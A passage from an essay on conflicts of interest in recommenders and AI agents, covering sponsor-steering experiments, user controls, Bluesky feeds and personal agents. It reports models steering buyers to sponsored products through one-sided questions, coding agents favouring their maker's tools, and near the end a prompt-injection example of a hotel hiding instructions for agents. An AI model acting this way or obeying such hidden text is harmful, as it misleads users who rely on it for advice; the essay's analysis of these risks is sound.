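A recommender given only the answer picks B for both buyers. That suits the second but is clearly wrong for the first, who never had a chance to mention the feature they cared about most. The recommender can favour the sponsor without being told who the sponsor is. In the hotel formula, λ can be zero in the final ranking because the sponsor's interest has already distorted u, the estimate of what the user wants.

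Li tested this on 40 simulated cases with GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than any in Wu and colleagues' study. A neutral question led to the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the model that the platform would benefit from one product, but that it should remain helpful, did not change this rate. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. This left the buyer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

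The mild instruction's lack of effect is reassuring, but a test of one model with invented products doesn't show that newer models resist such hints in general. Li had another model check 20 of the cases steered by the explicit instruction, and it judged that the final recommendation fitted the conversation in all 20. It identified the assistant's questions as one-sided when Li asked it separately whether they covered the real trade-off. An audit therefore has to examine what the assistant failed to ask as well as what it recommended.

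The party an assistant works for may matter too. Li writes that in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied which party an AI shopping agent represented. The paper's subtitle attributes a bias towards sponsors to the assigned role. In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, AI agents shopping for a buyer became less likely to choose a product when it had a "Sponsored" badge. A payment that wins a product a recommendation from the seller's assistant could therefore make the buyer's assistant less likely to choose it.

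An assistant may also favour its own maker without being instructed to. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when AI coding agents could choose which company's software kit to use, Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time and OpenAI's Codex nearly always chose OpenAI's. Claude kept choosing Anthropic's even after being told that the rival's product was better. This preference need not be deliberate, since a model may be most familiar with its maker's tools, but a customer who paid for the worse tool would lose just as much either way.

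### From the laboratory to real products

These experiments do not show that any company gives its chatbot such instructions. The researchers wrote the system prompts and invented the customers, and no one bought anything. An operator could also train a model to prefer sponsors, which Wu and colleagues did not test, or keep advertisements away from the model, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT. The earlier drug-advertisement test had a similar limit.

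Paid material already reaches AI agents by another route, through the tools they call to search for products or compare services. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that agents can call through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, the researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 openly accessible tool servers, or 0.57%. Such advertising is rare but poorly labelled. Of 6,499 advertisements that the tools returned, only 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% gave none of the information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. The tool's owner had usually inserted the advertisement, so the company that runs the chatbot may not know about it either.

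The user sees such a label only if the model includes it, and in Wu and colleagues' tests the models usually left the sponsorship out. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching the label as separate data, which the app could display whatever the model wrote. This would work for a sponsored flight, but if a sponsor had influenced only the assistant's questions, there would be nothing to attach a label to.

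### How far an operator's instructions should go

There are good reasons to let operators set a model's priorities. An airline wants an assistant that sells its own flights, and a bank needs one that obeys the law and stays on topic. The operator pays for the service and is responsible for it. If users could override the operator's instructions just by asking, they could get a shop's assistant to reveal confidential data or give things away. Maier and colleagues describe a proposal by Wallace and others to train models on an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the operator's instructions above the user's. This ranking would also put a dishonest operator's instructions above the user's.

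A sensible limit depends on what the user has reason to believe. People who use an airline's own assistant know whose tickets it sells and can look elsewhere for others. But in one version of the flight test, the system prompt described the model as a source of "helpful advice and support" and then instructed it to guide customers to sponsors, so a customer would have mistaken a sales pitch for advice. An operator can narrow what an assistant does and still respect users' autonomy, but secretly using the assistant against the people it claims to advise violates that autonomy. A system prompt, unlike the weights in a ranking formula, usually states the operator's purpose in plain English, so a regulator who obtained it would have evidence much like Practice Fusion's internal emails.

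Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose a stricter limit for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip. They would place a duty of loyalty on both the company that trained the model and the company that deploys it. Both companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. The companies could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user consented to more. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions. *Designing Loyalty* argues that disclosure alone isn't enough because the user may never see the options that the agent passed over.

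The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026, contains a similar rule. It would forbid conduct that benefits an agent's provider "to the detriment of the user" and would have providers register with the FTC.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply their duty only where an agent has authority to act for the user, and would start with sectors such as health and finance. These limits keep the duty manageable and leave shops free to run sales assistants. But the duty would not cover a chatbot that recommends the $1,350 flight and lets the customer make the booking. It also would not cover a chatbot that sends someone who can't pay the rent to a payday lender, because that too is only advice, even though finance is one of the starting sectors and the harm could be far greater than the price of a flight.

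## Recommenders controlled by the user

A duty of loyalty restrains the company that runs a recommender. Another approach gives users more control over the recommender, so that they depend less on the company's good behaviour. The legal right to a feed without profiling is a small step in this direction. Some proposals go further by adding settings to an existing app. Others would give users a personal AI agent that might make the app unnecessary.

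### Settings and feedback buttons

In *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (2019), Harambam, Bountouridis and colleagues showed a mock news site to 21 Dutch readers in four focus groups. The site summarised a reader's history and had sliders for topics such as politics and sport. Readers could also choose among six ranking methods, including an "Explorer" that favoured articles popular with people unlike them and a "Wizard" that picked articles at random. They could then re-sort the resulting list.

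The readers liked the sliders and the choice of methods, but cared less for re-sorting because the software had already picked the articles. Some wanted to use the controls to change their own habits. One liked seeing what they actually read next to a slider for what they thought they should read more of, such as articles about art. In Harry Frankfurt's terms, the slider lets people act on a desire about their desires, which they can't express by clicking.

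Not everyone expected to use the controls. One reader said that opening a menu was "one click too far", and another said they would use the controls on a Saturday afternoon but not on weekdays. The articles contained only placeholder text, so the study shows what people thought of the controls, not how they would use them.

Another reader suspected that such controls would give only "an illusion of transparency and control", because the company would still make its money from personal data and advertisers. The hotel formula supports this suspicion, because better settings improve u, the estimate of what an option is worth to the user, but the operator still chooses λ, the weight on payment. Even if a traveller's settings let the site value hotels A and B exactly right, a λ of 1 would still put A first.

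Users may not notice whether a control works. Stray and colleagues describe an experiment by Vaccaro and others in which people were more satisfied with a system that had controls, even though the controls had random effects. In another study, by Loecherbach and others, people could adjust how varied their news was, but the variety they perceived was unrelated to the actual variety. A regulator therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to check a control, and would have to change the setting and measure how the recommendations change.

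In *Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani suggest that the law could make autonomy a design goal, as EU data protection law already does for privacy. Regulators would have to decide whether companies must actively support users' autonomy or only limit the harm their recommenders do to it. They also suggest letting users choose which group a recommender places them in, since recommenders often predict what someone will like from the behaviour of similar users. A fashion service, for example, could let customers say which gender they feel like when they browse. This is harmless for clothes, but a health app may need to know someone's biological sex to give safe advice.

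Djeffal and colleagues call experiments with user controls promising because participants actively used the controls. But Stray and colleagues report that most people don't use the controls on recommenders. Many don't know that the controls exist, find them hard to use or see no point in them. Both findings can be true, since people in an experiment usually hear about the controls from the researchers.

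People may also be more willing to use a control that keeps working once set. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people screen-time limits that were hard to override. About 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Buttons such as "not interested" require a new decision for each post, so a tired user can give up on them at any time.

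### Ranking by stated values

A topic slider can't express everything people want from a feed. Stray and colleagues point out that one post about football may invite friends to watch a match together while another reports the score. Someone who wants to stay in touch with friends would value the invitation much more, but a filter for "football" treats the two posts alike.

Language models can now make such distinctions. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a browser extension for X that lets users pick values from a library and choose how heavily each should count. A language model rates every post on those values, and the extension sorts the posts by a weighted sum:

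score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here each r is the post's rating on one value and each w is the weight the user gave that value. In an invented example, a user gives friendship a weight of 1 and power over others a weight of −1. A friend's holiday photos, rated 0.8 on friendship and 0 on power, score 0.8. An insult aimed at a politician, rated 0 on friendship and 0.7 on power, scores −0.7. Under the engagement ranking described earlier, the insult came first because people were more likely to reply to it.

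Such an extension can rearrange only the posts that X has already delivered. *Bonsai* (2025) instead presents a system that builds a separate feed from posts on Bluesky, a social network with open software. The user describes in ordinary language what the feed is for, and the system proposes sources, collects posts, compares them with the user's preferences and ranks them. The user also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity should count.

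Giving users control doesn't resolve the conflict between what people want and what is good for them. Stray and colleagues ask what a recommender should do when someone who appears to have an eating disorder requests dieting videos. Following the request could make the person ill, but overruling it means guessing from their behaviour that they have an illness and acting on that guess.

### Compass and the problem of forgetting

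Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that keeps asking people what they want while they watch YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write requests such as "see more science facts" or "avoid video games". A language model describes each upcoming video from its title, other details and three still images. The extension then compares these descriptions with the requests and removes unwanted videos before they appear.

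When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "see more" wish, Compass searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's recommender suggests more like them. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts a matching video itself. It also shows short questions in the feed, such as whether a video about human culture counts as a fun fact.

Eight people used Compass and seven used a manual version, in which they had to leave the feed to edit their wishes and press a button to realign it. The trial lasted ten days, with up to five half-hour sessions on a computer.

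| Average per person | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that matched a "see more" wish | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Viewing time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing wishes | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |

Both groups wrote similar numbers of wishes, so the manual group did care what was in their feeds. But its seven members changed an existing wish only once between them, and they pressed the button fewer than two times on average. One forgot about the system and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". This suggests that people may neglect controls because they forget them, not because they are happy with the default.

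The trial is too small to support firm conclusions, and Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive. They recruited the 15 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24, from a university population through personal connections and word of mouth. The main measure, the share of matching videos, also favours Compass because Compass inserts such videos into the feed. Compass users rated their time as better spent, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how many unwanted videos people saw. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that software can fill a feed with what people ask for than that doing so benefits them.

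Compass also works by sending YouTube false signals. A user may see this as self-defence against a recommender that learns from their weak moments, but YouTube has a strong incentive to detect and block it. A video's maker might also count viewers who never watched it.

### Authenticity and self-discovery

Brown argues that even a recommender that gave people exactly what they asked for would not be enough for authenticity, or being true to oneself. Part of authenticity is acting on desires one endorses, as in Frankfurt's account, and stated wishes help a recommender support this. But people also have to find out what they want, and other people's suggestions often help with that.

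Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". She would probably never have seen the series or the playlist if both services had shown her only what she requested. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on an algorithm to find out what they feel are giving up responsibility for making up their own minds. Brown replies that House took the recommendations as a reason to ask herself a question rather than as an answer.

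An unexplained recommendation can also mislead users. In an invented case, Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslims. She concludes that she is behaving like a conservative and sees less of her relatives. But the software may have chosen the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what they mean by "users like you". Letting people choose their own group, as Djeffal and colleagues propose, would prevent Farah's mistake, but it wouldn't have helped House, who didn't yet know which group to choose.

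Brown suggests that a recommender could tell users which group's tastes they seem to share and ask whether they would like more of the same. The message would have to be discreet, because it would reveal a guess about something private. Users could also ask for surprises in, perhaps, one item out of ten. The argument is a good reason to leave room for unexpected suggestions, but it doesn't support letting advertisers choose them, because travellers learn nothing about themselves from being shown a hotel that paid for its position.

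### Ranking services from outside the platform

Users who change settings or install browser extensions still depend on the platform's ranking. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has proposed opening the ranking to competitors. Under his proposal, which Brown quotes, users could connect an outside service, called middleware, to their social media account. For example, a coalition of universities might offer a filter for reliable news sources.

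Bluesky has worked this way since 2023. Anyone can build a "custom feed", and users can pin as many as they like. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes one such feed for academic papers, explains that when a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server the feed's maker has chosen, and the server returns a ranked list of posts.

This arrangement largely meets Philip Pettit's objection to unchecked power, because users no longer have to leave the network to stop using a ranking they distrust. They can unpin a custom feed in seconds and keep the same account, friends and posts.

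Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, studied how people use Bluesky's custom feeds. In January 2026 they collected data on 88,302 feeds and identified 33.2 million accounts. About 42,000 people, or roughly one account in 800, had built a feed. Nearly half of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median feed had three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The feeds had 1.32 million likes in total, so at most 4% of accounts had liked one. Bluesky doesn't reveal who pins or views a feed, so actual use may be higher.

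Middleware can be useful even if few people build it, because others can use what they make. But most of these feeds are simple. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed makers, nearly all of whom selected posts by keyword or hashtag. The makers said they lacked detailed data on how people used their feeds. Bluesky has better data but doesn't share it with them. A few tool makers have also gained influence, since one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. Users can choose among thousands of feeds, but they still depend on a few companies or volunteers to keep those feeds running.

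Feed makers also need money. Zhou and colleagues found that they work as unpaid hobbyists and disagree about whether they should earn more than their costs. One widely used tool lets them run advertisements, and the maker of a news feed with more than 10,000 likes already does so openly. If a feed maker also took payment to rank posts higher, users would face the same conflict of interest as before, with a different operator. They could leave more easily, but they would first have to know about the payment.

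The largest platforms have little reason to copy Bluesky. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) notes that centralised platforms have ended public access to the interfaces that outside software uses to read their posts. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, say that middleware has largely stalled despite Bluesky's feeds, because platforms won't share their records of users' behaviour. Platforms cite competition and data protection law. The privacy argument serves their interests, but it has some merit, because every outside service that receives personal data is another place where it can leak.

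### Learning from users without collecting their data

Federated learning could reduce the privacy problem. Each person's device trains a copy of the recommender on that person's history and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model, with random noise added to hide individual tastes. The server averages everyone's changes and sends back an improved model.

In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran such a system for nearly eight weeks with 22 people in six countries and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. Participants could switch between a personalised list and one that gave a 60% share to a wider range of genres. They could also see why the system suggested a title, and stop sharing updates.

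Participants changed their settings 248 times, an average of about 11 changes each, or one every five days. This is far more than the manual group made in the Compass trial, though a few enthusiasts may have made most of the changes. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5. They clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of the more varied ones, and Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation when they have a choice.

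The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Clicks record what people did with each list but don't establish which list they chose or were glad to have. If the two rates come from equal shares of the 1,867 recommendations the researchers collected, the gap of 3.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Slokom and Bellogin report no significance test or control group. The trial does show that a small system can give users some control without collecting their viewing histories.

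A ranking can serve someone other than the user even when the data stays on the user's device. Participants chose between two objectives that the researchers had written, and no sponsor was involved. A company could use the same technique to learn which paid suggestions people accept without seeing any individual's history.

### Agents that choose for the user

A personal AI agent would give users the most power, because it could do without the platform's ranking. Lazar and colleagues propose an agent that keeps a written description of the user's preferences and a record of what it has already shown. It searches the web for new material and ranks what it finds. Instead of checking X for research papers, a user could receive one digest drawn from archives, blogs and forums. The agent could also follow friends across several networks. Users could ask why an item appeared and correct the description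 of their preferences, though the agent's explanation might not match how it made the choice.

The agent judges items by reading them, so it doesn't need a platform's records of what millions of other people clicked. It could also take over tasks that users forget. In the flight tests, asking for a neutral comparison table protected only the customers who thought to do it, but an agent could ask every time.

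Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and suggests they could be modestly paternalistic if they were open about it. For example, a user could tell the agent in the evening to show no more videos after eleven. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this would let the reflective self decide before the impulsive self takes over.

Writing and revising these instructions takes effort, and Lazar and colleagues admit there is no easy solution. They hope that good design can balance users' instructions with effortless reading. The Compass trial offers some support for this hope, since people often revised their wishes when prompted with questions. But an agent that asked too many questions would be as tiresome as a settings page.

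Platforms could also block agents. Lazar predicted in 2024 that the major ones would "undoubtedly restrict" agents from browsing their sites for users. They would do this to protect their income, because people don't see the advertisements in a feed that an agent reads for them. If everyone used an agent, people would have to pay for the sites in some other way. Lazar and colleagues think regulators have good reason to support open access, but they note that the EU's interoperability rule for large platforms covered only messaging apps as of 2025.

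A seller who can't pay the agent might try to trick it with a prompt injection attack, hiding instructions in a web page that the agent may follow when it reads the page. A hotel, for example, could hide a line telling agents to recommend it above its rivals. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that no current system is immune to such attacks, and that a hijacked agent would hold a detailed description of its user.

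The company behind the agent also has to earn money. Suppose an agent costs $60 a year to run and its user books ten hotels a year. A commission of $6 a booking would cover the cost, and if every hotel paid the same, the commission wouldn't affect the order. But a hotel that wanted more bookings could offer $10, and the company would then gain by giving payment some weight in the ranking. That weight would be the company's own λ, replacing the booking site's, and if it were 1, hotel A would rank first again.

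This conflict could be worse than the one it replaced, because a booking site affects a few trips a year, while an agent might choose someone's news, hotels and medicines and know about their debts. *Lecture II* (2024) argues that agents could in principle work only for their users and show them no advertisements, but says the platforms that agents threaten are more likely to build them. Lazar and colleagues also warn that agents could give technology companies finer control over people's lives.

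Users could pay for a subscription instead, or run an open-weight model on their own computer. A subscription removes the need for sponsors, but the company could still take sponsors' money, so subscribers might still want a duty of loyalty to back up its promises. People who run the model themselves can read and change its instructions, which makes a hidden sponsor much harder to add. But the model may still have learned to favour its maker's products, as the coding agents seemed to, and few people will want to maintain their own recommender. For everyone else, control depends on being able to move their written preferences to a rival agent, so they don't have to explain them again when they switch.
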